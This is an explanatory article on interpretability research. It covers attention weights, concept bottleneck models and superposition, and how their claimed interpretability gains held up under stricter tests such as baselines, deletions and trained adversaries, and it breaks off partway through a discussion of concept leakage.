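# Interpretability Gains That Did Not Survive Stricter Evaluation: A Comparison Across Model Families

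## What counts as an interpretability gain, and what is a stricter test of one?

Interpretability research tries to explain, in terms a person can follow, how a trained machine learning model arrives at its outputs. Neural networks are especially hard to explain because training adjusts thousands to billions of numbers without requiring any one of them to mean something to a person. Researchers have therefore proposed networks, and methods of analyzing them, that they expected people to understand more easily. An interpretability gain is a claimed improvement in how well people understand a model, compared with an ordinary model of similar ability.

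Five such proposals have each faced a stricter test than the one that first supported them. Attention weights are the proportions a model uses when it averages information across inputs such as the words of a text, and many authors took them to show which words mattered. Concept bottleneck models first predict named concepts, such as the colour of a bird's wing, and then the label. Prototype networks compare a new image with stored pieces of training images. Softmax linear units change the arithmetic inside a language model to try to make each unit respond to one thing. Sparse autoencoders are separate networks that express another network's internal values as a sum of a few learned directions. Judging how these proposals fared requires some technical background and, even more, care about what "interpretable" means.

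### Layers, softmax and layer norm

A neural network processes its input in layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers and produces a new list, with one neuron producing each new number. The neuron multiplies every incoming number by a weight, adds up the products, adds a constant (its bias) and applies a simple activation function to the total. Suppose the incoming numbers are 2 and 1, and a neuron has weights 3 and −4 and a bias of −1. Its total is 6 − 4 − 1 = 1. ReLU, a common activation function, replaces negative totals with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged, so the neuron outputs 1. A second neuron with weights −1 and 1 and no bias has a total of −1, so it outputs 0. These outputs, 1 and 0, are the layer's activations, which the next layer takes as input.

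Softmax turns any list of numbers into positive shares that add up to 1. It raises e (about 2.718) to the power of each number and divides each result by the sum of all the results. The list 2, 1, 0 becomes 0.67, 0.24, 0.09. The further apart the numbers are, the larger the share that goes to the largest, so 6, 3, 0 becomes roughly 0.95, 0.05, 0.002. Attention weights are shares of this sort. The text classifiers studied in *Staying True to Your Word* (Tutek and Šnajder, 2020) compute one list of activations per word, multiply each list by that word's attention weight, and add up the results to get a single summary of the text.

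Layer norm subtracts the mean of a layer's values, divides by their standard deviation, and then applies a learned scale and shift to each neuron. *Layer Normalization* (Ba, Kiros and Hinton, 2016) introduced it to speed up training, not to make networks easier to interpret. Take five neurons with values 0, 0, 0, 0 and 5. The mean is 1 and the standard deviation is 2, so before the learned adjustment the first four values become −0.5 and the last becomes 2. Starting from 0, 0, 0, 0 and 0.05 gives the same result, because the division cancels any common scale. A weak pattern therefore comes out as large as a strong one. A neuron's normalised value also depends on the other neurons in the layer. If the fourth neuron also rises to 5, the fifth drops from 2 to about 1.2, although its original value is unchanged.

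### Features, and neurons with several meanings

Some neurons in a network respond to roughly one recognisable thing. Others are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated features. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) described a neuron in InceptionV1, an image classifier, that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. They looked for a subtle visual property shared by all three and concluded there was none. Polysemantic neurons also make the connections between neurons harder to interpret, because a link between two neurons with five meanings each amounts to 25 possible links that cannot be considered separately.

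A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, usually as a direction in the space of its activations. With two neurons, a direction is an arrow on a flat sheet, such as one part of the first neuron to two parts of the second, or either neuron alone. This definition is loose. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) considered three versions and leaned towards calling a feature any property that a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron to, but they warned against settling on a definition too early. So there is no agreed list of a network's features against which to check a claim to have found them.

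Elhage and colleagues also proposed superposition as an explanation for polysemantic neurons. In superposition, a network stores more features than it has neurons by letting features share neurons. They trained a very small network to compress five features into two dimensions and then recover them. When every feature was usually present, the network kept only the two most important. When each feature was absent 80 per cent of the time, it stored four, as two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90 per cent, it stored all five, arranged in a pentagon.

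Superposition causes interference between features. Suppose five features are represented by arrows of length one that form a regular pentagon. A single active feature reads as 1 along its own arrow, 0.31 along each of the two neighbouring arrows and −0.81 along the two far ones. ReLU removes the negative readings, and a small negative bias removes the 0.31s but also reduces the true signal. If two features that are not neighbours are active together, each reads as only 0.19, while the inactive feature between them reads as 0.62, so the network recovers the wrong one. Superposition helps only if such collisions are rare, which is why it appears when features are sparse. Whether large networks behave this way is a separate question, and Elhage and colleagues called it "very unclear" what to generalise from their toy models.

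Superposition and polysemantic neurons are easy to confuse, but a neuron can be polysemantic without superposition. Two neurons can represent two features without superposition, but if the feature directions lie at 45 degrees to the neuron axes, both neurons respond to both features. A polysemantic neuron may therefore result from superposition or only from features that don't align with individual neurons, and the remedies differ.

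### What "interpretable" can mean

Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, defined interpretability as the ability to explain or present something to a human in understandable terms, which leaves open what the human should then be able to do. Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, argued that the word covers several distinct ideas. A model has simulatability if a person could take the input and the model's parameters and work through every step to the prediction in reasonable time. It has decomposability if each input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive explanation, even if nobody could hold the whole model in mind. Lipton also listed understanding of the training algorithm, and he distinguished all three from explanations produced after the fact, which can be useful without showing how the model works.

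Simulatability and decomposability do not always go together. A small neural network may be easier to simulate than a linear model with thousands of inputs or a very deep decision tree. Decomposability can also mislead. The weight that a linear model gives to vaccination when it predicts flu risk may be positive or negative depending on whether the model also has the patient's age and immune status. Lipton concluded that any claim of interpretability should first define the term. Ten years later, *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) still called the concept ill-defined while relying on his categories. Claims about attention weights, single neurons or named concepts are mostly claims of decomposability, since nobody proposes to simulate a whole language model by hand.

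An explanation can also be plausible without being faithful. It is plausible if it convinces people, and faithful if it matches what the model actually computed. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) gives a hypothetical example. A system answers questions about a text and highlights the words that supposedly drove its answer. It highlights random content words when the answer is right and random punctuation when the answer is wrong. Users soon do better with the highlights than without, because sensible-looking highlights go with correct answers. But the system picks the highlights at random, so they don't show how it reached its answer.

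They concluded from this that human judgement of an explanation's quality measures plausibility and cannot establish faithfulness, since a person who could tell whether the explanation matched the model would not need it. The two are easy to confuse, even for people who know the distinction. Tutek and Šnajder began by requiring a faithful measure to reflect the model's true reasoning, then defined this more precisely as attention falling on the words that a human reader judges relevant. If a model classified film reviews by some quirk of punctuation, attention weights that correctly identified the quirk would fail that definition.

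### Why researchers measure with proxies

The direct way to test an interpretability gain is to give the model to the people who need it and see whether they do their work better. Doshi-Velez and Kim called this application-grounded evaluation and gave the example of doctors making diagnoses. Human-grounded evaluation simplifies the task so that lay volunteers can take part. In forward simulation, a volunteer sees an input and an explanation and must predict the model's output, whether or not that output is correct. Functionally-grounded evaluation involves no people and uses a formal quantity, such as the number of non-zero weights, as a proxy for how good the explanation is.

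A proxy measure is something easy to measure that stands in for interpretability. The formal quantities are proxies, and so is a rater's judgment of whether a neuron has an evident meaning, because labelling a neuron is not the same as understanding the network. Proxies dominate because experiments with specialists are slow and expensive, and because designers need a number that a computer can produce thousands of times during development. *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (2021) found that application-grounded evaluation was rare in language research. Proxies are still in use. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* labels one plot axis "Pruned circuit size (interpretability)", meaning the size of the smaller network left after the researchers removed what a task does not need.

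Doshi-Velez and Kim accepted proxies for interpretability but thought them most appropriate after a study with people had shown that the quantity tracks understanding. Without that evidence, a lower proxy value does not show that a model is easier to understand. A single proxy also cannot settle a comparison between different kinds of design, and they asked how anyone would rank a model sparse in features against one sparse in prototypes.

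### What makes a test stricter

Most of the tests that changed the conclusions used a better comparison, covered a wider range of inputs, intervened on the model, or hid from human raters what they were rating.

The first stricter test is comparison with a baseline, a simpler, random or untrained alternative, and it often takes the least work. The standard example is the saliency map, which shades each pixel of an image by how strongly the model's output depends on it. Developers had judged these maps largely by eye. *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (Chaszczewicz, 2023) recounts how Adebayo and colleagues in 2018 replaced the weights of trained networks with random ones, and separately trained networks on images with random labels. Only two of the methods they tested passed fully. Most of the others still produced a recognisable zero for a picture of the digit zero, although the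 network could classify no better than by guessing. Some numerical measures did detect differences between the maps that the eye missed, and later work argued that a failure reflects a particular combination of network, method and task. Still, a map that looks much the same after everything the network learned is removed is poor evidence about what it learned. Neurons can be compared with random combinations of neurons, and the essay *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* repeats the observation that individual neurons seem no more interpretable than these. If so, a high share of interpretable neurons is not evidence that neurons are special.

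Labeling a neuron from the few inputs that excite it most is quick but can mislead, because the neuron may respond to curves at full strength and to something else at half strength. Testing a wider range of inputs guards against this mistake. When Olah and colleagues argued that certain neurons detect curves, they also examined images that excited the neurons moderately, drew artificial curves with varying orientation and background, tried straight lines and sharp corners, and rotated the images to see the response fade. They offered seven lines of evidence in all and acknowledged that rare exceptions might exist.

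Causal manipulation means changing something and seeing whether the output changes as the explanation implies. In an erasure test, the researcher deletes the words that an explanation ranks highest, which should alter the prediction, or the words it ranks lowest, which should not. The test is useful because it can refute the explanation. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) argues that a check no explanation could fail provides no support for one. A weakness of erasure is that it assumes the parts of the input contribute independently. Other tests rest on other assumptions, and their results may disagree. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) describes all of these tests as proxies for a process nobody observes directly, and *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) analyses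 how criteria come to rank the same explanations differently. A stricter test is therefore stricter in some respect, but its result is not definitive.

When people rate neurons, those who know which neurons come from the new design may try harder to find meanings in them. Blinding the raters removes this bias, and *Softmax Linear Units* reported its gain from randomised and blinded experiments. Blinded raters can still accept a label that is plausible but unfaithful.

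### Three ways to lose a gain

Suppose a new design raises the share of neurons that raters can label from 30 to 60 per cent. Saying that this gain "did not survive" could mean three things. Raters might also label 60 per cent of the neurons when the same design has random weights, in which case the gain has vanished because the labels do not depend on what the network learned. With a wider sample of inputs, the figures might become 25 and 35 per cent, leaving a gain a third of its original size. Or the 60 per cent might hold while the remaining neurons become harder to read than before, so that interpretability improves in one part of the network and worsens in another. The SoLU paper raised this last possibility about its own result.

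Three recurrent failures cause such outcomes. In displaced complexity, one part of a network becomes easier to interpret because the computation that is hard to interpret has moved to another part. In proxy mismatch, a measure improves but the understanding it is meant to track does not. With a missing baseline, a good score means little because an untested, trivial alternative scores about as well.

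Not every counterexample discredits an explanation method. Jacovi and Goldberg expected determined critics to find one for nearly any method, because every explanation simplifies the model and so loses information. They proposed asking how faithful a method is for particular models, tasks and inputs, and whether that is enough for its intended use. Disputes also seldom end with the first strict test. Chaszczewicz found the same pattern in work on images, text and graphs. A method appears with a simple demonstration, a broader evaluation casts doubt on it, and further tests then disagree about when it works. For attention weights, the broader evaluation came in 2019, some years after researchers began treating the weights as explanations, and the debate was still open when Chaszczewicz wrote in 2023.

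## Do attention weights show why a model made its prediction?

A text classifier with attention turns each word into a list of numbers, and an encoder turns these lists into one hidden vector per position in the text. A scoring function gives each hidden vector a score, sometimes by comparing it with a query such as a question about the text. Softmax converts the scores into attention weights. For example, scores of 2.2 and 0 become weights of 0.9 and 0.1. An output layer then makes the prediction from the weighted sum of the hidden vectors.

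The output layer receives only this weighted sum, so a word with a weight of 0.6 seems bound to matter more than a word with a weight of 0.02. Researchers shaded each word in a text by its weight and took the darkest words as the reasons for the prediction. In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) listed six papers that claimed attention makes models interpretable, and admitted in a footnote that one of them had made a similar claim himself.

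### A weight on a position is not a weight on a word

Attention multiplies each position's hidden vector by a weight and adds the results, so the effect of the weights depends on the vectors. Suppose two positions have the hidden vectors (1.0, 0.2) and (0.98, 0.22). Weights of 0.9 and 0.1 give the sum (0.998, 0.202), and reversing them gives (0.982, 0.218). An output layer that doubles the first number, subtracts the second and converts the total into a probability would return 0.857 for the first sum and 0.851 for the second. Heat maps of the two sets of weights would highlight different words, but the prediction barely changes. If the second vector were (−1.0, 0.2), the same reversal would move the probability from 0.80 to 0.14.

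The encoder can make the hidden vectors at different words resemble each other. The models in the early debate mostly used a recurrent encoder, which reads the words in order and updates a running summary at each step. An LSTM is a recurrent network designed to retain information over longer stretches, and a BiLSTM runs one LSTM from each end of the text and joins the two summaries at every position. In "this was not a good film", the vector at "film" may therefore already contain information from "not good". A large weight on that vector is a weight on a summary of the sentence, although the heat map shades only "film". *Rethinking Attention-Model Explainability through Faithfulness Violation Test* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2022) cites 2020 work by Mohankumar and colleagues that traced the failure of attention explanations in LSTMs to this similarity between hidden states.

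### The 2019 tests

Jain and Wallace held that faithful attention weights should agree with other measures of how much each word matters, and that different weights should lead to different predictions. They trained models on seven text classification tasks (including film reviews, news topics and hospital discharge summaries), four question-answering tasks, and one task of judging whether one sentence follows from another. Most of the results concern BiLSTM encoders. For contrast, they trained models with a much simpler "average" encoder, which transforms each word separately, so each hidden vector contains no information about neighbouring words.

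For the first condition, they ranked the words of each text by attention weight, gradient and leave-one-out score. The gradient measures how strongly the output responds to a tiny change in a word while the attention weights stay fixed. The leave-one-out score is the change in output after deleting the word. They compared rankings with Kendall's τ, which is 1 if two rankings order every pair of words the same way and 0 if they agree on half the pairs. A τ of 0.4 means that the rankings agree on about 70 per cent of pairs.

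With BiLSTM encoders, the mean τ between attention and gradients ranged from 0.08, on one class of a task that separates hockey posts from baseball posts, to 0.47, on one class of the diabetes summaries. The mean τ between attention and leave-one-out ranged from 0.05 to 0.44. With the average encoder, which does not mix words, the mean τ between attention and gradients ranged from 0.48 to 0.84. On long film reviews, for example, it was about 0.65, compared with 0.37 for the BiLSTM. Long texts contain many irrelevant words whose ranking is close to random, and Jain and Wallace acknowledged that these could lower τ artificially. But such noise should also lower the agreement between gradients and leave-one-out, and those two measures agreed with each other better than attention agreed with either, except on the sentence-inference task.

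To test the second condition, they first shuffled each text's weights at random 100 times, leaving the hidden vectors unchanged. In many texts where one word had a large weight, shuffling changed the prediction little. For example, the model scored one review at 0.01, meaning almost certainly negative, with heavy weight on the word "waste". The median change after shuffling was 0.006.

For each text, they also searched for weights that differed as much as possible from the originals but changed the output by no more than 0.01, or 0.05 for question answering. They measured the difference by Jensen-Shannon divergence, which is 0 for identical weights and about 0.69 for weights with no overlap. The divergence often came close to that maximum. For the review above, the search found weights that emphasised "was" instead of "waste" and left the score at 0.01. The main exception was the diabetes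 task. When a summary indicated diabetes, a few words were decisive, and moving the weight away from them changed the prediction.

A heavily weighted word need not matter much if an encoder has spread the word's information over the text. *Is Attention Interpretable?* (Serrano and Smith, 2019) uses an easier test that leaves out the encoder and checks only whether the weights rank the hidden vectors by their importance to the output layer. Serrano and Smith set chosen weights to zero, rescaled the rest to sum to 1, and checked whether the predicted class changed. They used four datasets with five or ten classes each, and models with a final attention layer over either words or sentences.

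Deleting the most heavily weighted item usually affected the output more than deleting a random one, as expected if attention weights reflect importance, but the effects were small. In the models with a recurrent encoder and attention over sentences, neither deletion changed the predicted class for 84 to 90 per cent of test documents, even though these models typically spread attention over ten or fewer sentences. Redundancy probably explains part of this, since any one of several sentences about sport may be enough to label a question "sports".

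They then deleted items from the top of a ranking downwards until the predicted class changed. A good ranking should need few deletions. They compared ranking by attention weight with ranking at random, by gradient, and by the product of gradient and attention weight. Attention often beat the random ranking. But in all 16 models with an encoder, the gradient ranking needed fewer deletions than attention on at least 1.6 times as many documents as it needed more. In ten of the 16, it needed fewer on more than half of the documents. In the models with attention over individual words, the class often changed only after a large part of the text was deleted, whichever ranking was used, so even a correct ranking would have given a person a very long list of reasons.

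The type of encoder again made a large difference. Decisions changed after fewer deletions when the encoder combined each word only with its close neighbours, and after far fewer when there was no encoder. In the models without an encoder, attention ranked items about as well as gradients did, or better. Those models were also less accurate. For attention over words, removing the recurrent encoder lowered accuracy by 3 to 6 percentage points, depending on the dataset. Because the weights were most informative in the less accurate models, they are harder to count as an interpretability gain over an ordinary model of similar accuracy.

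### The reply: "an" explanation or "the" explanation

In *Attention is not not Explanation*, Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) found the correlation experiments convincing but objected to the alternative weights. Jain and Wallace had detached the weights from the part of the model that computes them and set new ones directly, separately for each text, so no trained model had produced the alternative weights.

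In the two-vector example, weights of 0.9 and 0.1 require scores 2.2 apart, but the hidden vectors are only about 0.03 apart, so the scoring function would have to be extremely steep to produce that gap. A trained model would normally give both positions similar weights, and its heat map would not single out either one. The search could also adjust many weights to reproduce a single number. An average film review in the data has 179 tokens (words or pieces of words), each with its own weight.

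They also argued that attention offers *an* explanation, not *the* explanation, so a second set of weights that leads to the same prediction does not make the first set false or meaningless. The strength of this argument depends on what someone wants from an explanation. If a plausible account is enough, alternatives are no objection, and the right test is to ask people whether they find the account plausible. Jain and Wallace wanted a faithful account of why the model made its prediction. Wiegreffe and Pinter conceded that, for this purpose, Jain and Wallace's demand for exclusivity is well defined and their counterfactual approach valuable. They therefore reran it with better controls, on six of the two-class tasks and with LSTM encoders only.

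Wiegreffe and Pinter first added a missing baseline by training the same models with all attention weights fixed to be equal. They compared F1 scores, a measure of accuracy from 0 to 1 that balances missed cases against false alarms. On the two news-and-posts tasks, the models with equal weights scored 0.960 and 0.934, compared with 0.964 and 0.942 for those with learned weights. A model that does nearly as well without learned weights is a poor test of what those weights explain. As they put it, "attention is not explanation if you don't need it". They dropped both tasks and kept four, though they considered one of these, which uses short sentences from film reviews, borderline.

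For the second control, they trained eight more models that differed only in their random starting values. If ordinary retraining changes the attention weights a lot, it is unremarkable that an adversary can too. The weights hardly varied between runs on the review sentences, but they varied a lot on discharge summaries without diabetes, so the divergent weights that Jain and Wallace had found on those summaries were much less surprising.

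Wiegreffe and Pinter next tested whether the learned weights carry information that another model can use. They built a simple network that processes each word without access to its neighbours, and compared three ways of setting the weights it used to combine the words. The weights were all equal in one version, learned by the simple network itself in another, and copied from the trained LSTM in the third.

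| Model and source of its weights | Diabetes | Anaemia | Review sentences | Full reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM, learned attention | 0.775 | 0.938 | 0.831 | 0.902 |
| LSTM, equal weights | 0.706 | 0.899 | 0.822 | 0.879 |
| Word-by-word network, equal weights | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Word-by-word network, its own learned weights | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| Word-by-word network, weights from the LSTM | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
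| Word-by-word network, weights from a trained adversary | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The simple network had higher F1 scores on all four tasks with the LSTM's attention weights than with weights it learned itself, though the margin is tiny on the review sentences and large only on the diabetes task. Attention weights therefore pick out words that are useful for predicting the label.

The last row comes from their final experiment, in which they trained an adversary as a complete model, with one set of parameters for all texts. Training rewarded it for matching the ordinary model's predictions while keeping its attention weights as different as possible. On each of the four tasks, they found an adversary whose F1 score matched the ordinary model's and whose attention weights had a mean Jensen-Shannon divergence from the original weights of between 0.41 and 0.51, out of a possible 0.69.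 Models trained only to copy the predictions, with no reward for different weights, stayed within 0.1 of the original weights. So training does not produce such different weights by itself, but it can when rewarded for doing so, with very little loss of accuracy. Wiegreffe and Pinter concluded that attention is easy to manipulate on most of these tasks, though the text-by-text search had made it look considerably easier than it is.

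The adversaries' weights were mostly poor guides for the simple network, and the paper treats this as evidence that the ordinary weights reflect something the model has learned about the words. The result is clearest for full film reviews, where the adversary itself scored 0.905 but the simple network scored only 0.700 with its weights, well below its score with equal weights. The diabetes result is less clear because the version of the adversary used as a guide was already a weaker classifier than the ordinary model (0.690 against 0.775). On anaemia, the adversary's weights worked as well as the ordinary ones.

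### Which of the original tests hold up

The correlation test holds up without the tasks that the equal-weights baseline disqualified. Its lowest figures came from one of those tasks, the hockey and baseball posts, but the mean τ with gradients was still only between 0.37 and 0.47 on the four tasks that Wiegreffe and Pinter kept. *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* (Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau, 2024) recounts a different objection from Neely and colleagues, who argued in 2021 that agreement between explanation methods should not count as a test unless some ground truth is available. Jain and Wallace themselves said that gradients and deletions are imperfect measures. The improvement with simple encoders is harder to dismiss, since the same measures agreed much better with attention there.

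The text-by-text adversarial search does not show that the alternative weights are equally good explanations. The trained adversary is stronger evidence, but it supports only a milder version of that conclusion. The objection about detached weights also applies to shuffling if the aim is to show that a shuffled heat map explains the prediction as well as the real one. But shuffling also supports a narrower claim, that the output would have been nearly the same had the weights fallen elsewhere. This claim does not depend on whether a trained model would ever produce the shuffled weights, and it contradicts the explanation that "the model called this review negative because it attended to *waste*."

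The frozen-weights test also leaves open whether attention weights are faithful explanations. It shows that the weights identify words that help to predict the label, and Wiegreffe and Pinter described this importance as independent of any one model. That is useful for exploring a dataset, but it is weaker evidence about how a particular LSTM reached a particular prediction, because the LSTM's output layer receives hidden vectors that already contain information from other words. For example, the adversaries predicted well while weighting positions whose words were of little use on their own, most likely because their encoders had carried the useful information to those positions.

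Serrano and Smith's deletion results, which the reply did not target, bear most directly on the practical question. Attention weights are a noisy guide to what matters to a prediction, better than chance but worse than a gradient in most models with an encoder.

### Training attention to look right

If learned attention weights fall on the wrong words, a developer can train them to fall on the right ones. Zhong, Shao and McKeown (2019) did this in *Fine-grained Sentiment Analysis with Faithful Attention*, for a task where a model must judge how one person or thing in a sentence regards or affects another. Human annotators marked the words that express the relation, such as "respect" in "I respect my collaborator". An extra term in the training objective penalised attention weights that departed from the marked words. Below, "supervised" attention is trained this way, and "ordinary" attention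 is what the same LSTM model learns without the extra term.

Supervision improved scores on every version of the task, by about 5 to 8 points. It also made the weights more convincing to crowd workers on the MPQA corpus, a collection of texts with annotated opinions. The workers judged heat maps from the two models on examples that both had classified correctly, giving about 700 evaluations. They considered the supervised attention sensible 93.3 per cent of the time and the ordinary attention 87.9 per cent. When they compared the two maps, they preferred the supervised one in 34.7 per cent of cases and the ordinary one in 18.0 per cent, and called the rest draws.

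Zhong and colleagues then checked faithfulness separately. They masked each word in turn to find the one whose removal lowered the model's confidence most, and measured how far down the attention ranking it was. With supervised attention on MPQA, it was about 17 words down. The words ranked above it held 0.69 of the total weight on average, whereas a random ranking would give 0.5. Although people liked the maps, they were worse than chance at identifying the word the model relied on most.

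The same method worked on their second corpus, which records whether one thing is good or bad for another. Ordinary attention did worse than random there. When the prediction was correct, words ranked above the most influential one held 0.78 of the attention weight. In one example, attention fell on the target of the relation and missed the verb "hurt". Supervision reduced the weight above the most influential word to 0.10 and the number of words to inspect from about 8 to 2, and 100 annotated examples achieved nearly all of the improvement. Zhong and colleagues suspected that annotation length explained the difference between the corpora, since annotators marked fewer than two words on average in the second corpus and more than four in MPQA, including words the model did not need. The test considers only the single most influential word, so it would miss cases where several words matter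 jointly. Even so, plausibility and faithfulness improved together on the second corpus but not on MPQA, and the ratings alone could not have shown this difference.

### Attention in transformers

In these experiments, a final attention layer fed the output layer directly. Transformers, the networks behind current language models, have many attention layers, each with several heads, which are attention mechanisms that run in parallel. In each head, every position has its own set of weights over other positions. A heat map of a transformer therefore summarizes many sets of weights, and its maker has to choose how to combine them.

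Lopardo and colleagues worked out what an attention map omits in the simplest case, a classifier with one attention layer. The model multiplies each word's weight by a value vector computed from that word, sums the results, and applies a final linear layer. With one head, a word's contribution to the output is its attention weight times the number the final layer assigns to its value vector. Suppose three words have weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and the final layer assigns their value vectors 0, −2 and 5. Their contributions are 0, −0.6 and 0.5. The output is −0.1, a negative classification, and the word with the most weight contributed nothing to it. The weights alone don't show this. They also don't show that the second and third words push the output in opposite directions, because weights are never negative.

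They proved that explanations based on gradients, and those of LIME, a method that fits a simple model to the effects of deleting words, do take the final layer into account. In their model, the gradient is also roughly proportional to the attention weight, which may explain some of the agreement between the two in shallow networks. They warned that this may not hold in deeper ones. They concluded that such methods, despite their own flaws, capture more than the weights do. In one of their examples, taking either the average or the maximum across heads made "popular" the most important word in a review, and none of the other methods agreed.

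Liu and colleagues tested whether the inputs that an explanation ranks highest actually support the model's prediction. They removed or masked the top-ranked input and counted a violation if the model's confidence in its prediction rose. Across nine datasets of text and images, raw attention weights were among the worst of nine explanation methods, and multiplying attention by its gradient reduced the violations considerably. An attention weight doesn't show whether an input supported or opposed the prediction, but a person who looks at a shaded image region to learn why a model answered "donut" assumes that the region supported the answer.

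The mixing problem returns in a stronger form in models with many layers. In *LLMs Explain't*, Abdelhalim, Edinger and colleagues (2026) looked for heads that connect a specific word with a more general one, such as "Labradoodle" with "dog". The usual approach assumes that the vector at a word's position still represents that word in later layers. They traced these vectors and reported that, by the middle layers, each had become a mixture of several positions and no longer pointed in nearly the same direction as the original word's vector. They also shuffled the words' vectors, added noise to the attention scores and swapped positions, but the heat maps still looked linguistically structured.

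If that holds generally, a structured heat map is not evidence of a relation between words, for the same reason that a saliency map produced even with random weights is not evidence of learning. But the report gives no figures for the attention experiments, and the structure of the maps was judged by eye. A vector can also move away from its starting direction and still represent mainly one word. The finding agrees with the earlier results on recurrent encoders, but it needs a replication with measurements before it can be strong evidence by itself.

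*Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) examined why language models sometimes produce a word after being told not to, and found almost identical attention weights in failures and successes. In the cases where most failures occurred, the forbidden word received an average weight of 0.011 in failures and 0.012 in successes, and "do not" received 0.006 in both. These results don't support the explanation that the model fails because it attends to the forbidden word and neglects "do not". The study treats attention as a signal of where information is routed, not as a direct indicator of whether the model uses it.

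### Calibrating the weights against deletions

Recent work uses attention weights to predict the effects of deleting parts of the input, rather than testing whether the weights alone explain a prediction. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (2025) introduces AT2, a method for finding which parts of a text influenced what a language model wrote. AT2 deletes random subsets of the input tokens, measures how each deletion changes the model's output, and uses these measurements to learn one coefficient per attention head, which sets how much to rely on that head. It then explains a new output by combining the heads' weights using the learned coefficients, with no further deletions.

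"Learning to Attribute with Attention" reports that AT2 is about as reliable as methods that perform deletions for every new example, and several times more efficient. It worked even where averaging the weights over layers and heads was quite inaccurate. Using it to remove unimportant passages from the context improved the answers in a question-answering task. These results fit the 2019 evidence better than either slogan does. The weights carry information about influence, but it is spread unevenly over the heads, and averaging hides it. Because AT2's claim to faithfulness comes from the deletions used to fit it, the limits of deletion as a test also apply to AT2.

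*Real-Time Visual Attribution Streaming in Thinking Model* (2026) applies the same idea to models that answer questions about images. For each stretch of generated text and each image region, it collects the mean attention weight from every head in every layer (1,152 numbers for a model with 32 layers and 36 heads per layer) and uses them to predict what would happen if the region were blocked. The model computes these weights anyway, so collecting them adds almost no computation. The weights came only from examples where the model's final answer was correct, so the predictions have not been shown to hold for wrong answers, which are often the ones people most need explained.

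## Do concept bottleneck models decide only through their named concepts?

Models already computed attention weights before researchers began to read them as explanations, whereas a concept bottleneck model is designed to produce its explanation. A concept predictor scores several named concepts, such as "bone spurs" or "narrowed joint", for an input such as a knee X-ray. A label predictor then predicts the label, such as the severity of arthritis, from those scores alone. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) named the design in *Concept Bottleneck Models* and described the prediction as depending on the input entirely through the concepts.

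Suppose the label predictor multiplies the score for bone spurs by 2 and the score for a narrowed joint by 1.5, then adds the results. Scores of 0.1 and 0.8 give a severity of 1.4, and a radiologist can see that the narrowed joint accounts for 1.2 of it. If she notices spurs that the concept predictor missed, she can set that score to 1, and the severity rises to 3.2. In a concept intervention like this one, a person replaces a predicted concept with its true value and lets the model predict the label again. An ordinary image classifier has no named concept scores to correct.

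Koh and colleagues compared three ways of training the two stages:

- **Independent training.** The concept predictor learns from inputs with annotated concepts, and the label predictor learns separately from the true concepts. The label predictor first receives predicted scores when the finished model is in use.
- **Sequential training.** The concept predictor learns alone, and the label predictor then learns from its predicted scores, so it can adapt to their errors.
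- **Joint training.** Both stages learn together to minimise λ × (concept error) + (label error), where the designer chooses λ. If λ is zero, the result is an ordinary network. If λ is small, the concept scores can drift away from their names whenever that helps to predict the label.

All three had error rates comparable to those of ordinary networks trained directly from input to label, so the interpretability gain seemed to come with almost no loss of accuracy. The basic design also does decide only through its concept scores, since the label predictor receives nothing else. The weak point is the assumption that a score named "bone spurs" carries information only about bone spurs.

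### How a score for one digit gives away the others

Most concept bottleneck models pass on "soft" scores between 0 and 1 rather than yes/no answers. Leakage is any information in a concept prediction beyond what the concept's true value carries.

To illustrate leakage, suppose a model must classify handwritten digits as odd or even using only two concepts, "is a 4" and "is a 5". If the label predictor receives the true yes/no answers, it can get every 4 and 5 right. For the other eight digits, both answers are "no" and half of the digits are odd, so it can only guess. If all ten digits are equally common, the best possible accuracy is 20 per cent plus half of 80 per cent, or 60 per cent.

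Now suppose that the concept predictor gives 7s and 9s a score of 0.05 for "is a 4", because they look a little like 4s, and gives the remaining digits 0.001. With the usual cutoff of 0.5, every yes/no answer is still correct. But the label predictor can learn that 0.05 means "odd". It can then label the other six digits (0, 1, 2, 3, 6 and 8) even and be right about four of them, which raises accuracy to 80 per cent. A person who inspects the model sees "not a 4, not a 5", which is true but has little to do with how the model reached the label.

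Lockhart, Marchesotti and colleagues (2022), in *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models*, ran this task with two known digits. They predicted the label from the three training images with the most similar concept scores, a method simple enough to show whether the scores hold any useful information. Average accuracy was 59.6 per cent with yes/no concepts, almost exactly the theoretical limit, and 64.2 per cent with soft scores. The difference is small, but all ten runs with soft scores were more accurate than any of the ten with yes/no concepts.

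Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) reported a starker version earlier, in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*. They removed every 4 and 5 from the training and test images but kept "is a 4" and "is a 5" as the concepts. The true answer to both was then always "no", so the concepts were useless for the task and accuracy should have been 50 per cent. Their model reached 69 per cent. In a similar experiment, Lockhart and colleagues found 67.3 per cent, which fell to 50.5 per cent when they turned the concept scores into yes/no answers.

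Mahinpei and colleagues traced the extra accuracy to how a soft score works. The score depends on how far an image lies from the boundary between "4" and "not 4", so it also reflects where the image lies among the others. In their data, the score for "is a 4" had a −0.72 correlation with the single direction along which the images varied most. That direction alone predicted odd or even with 86 per cent accuracy.

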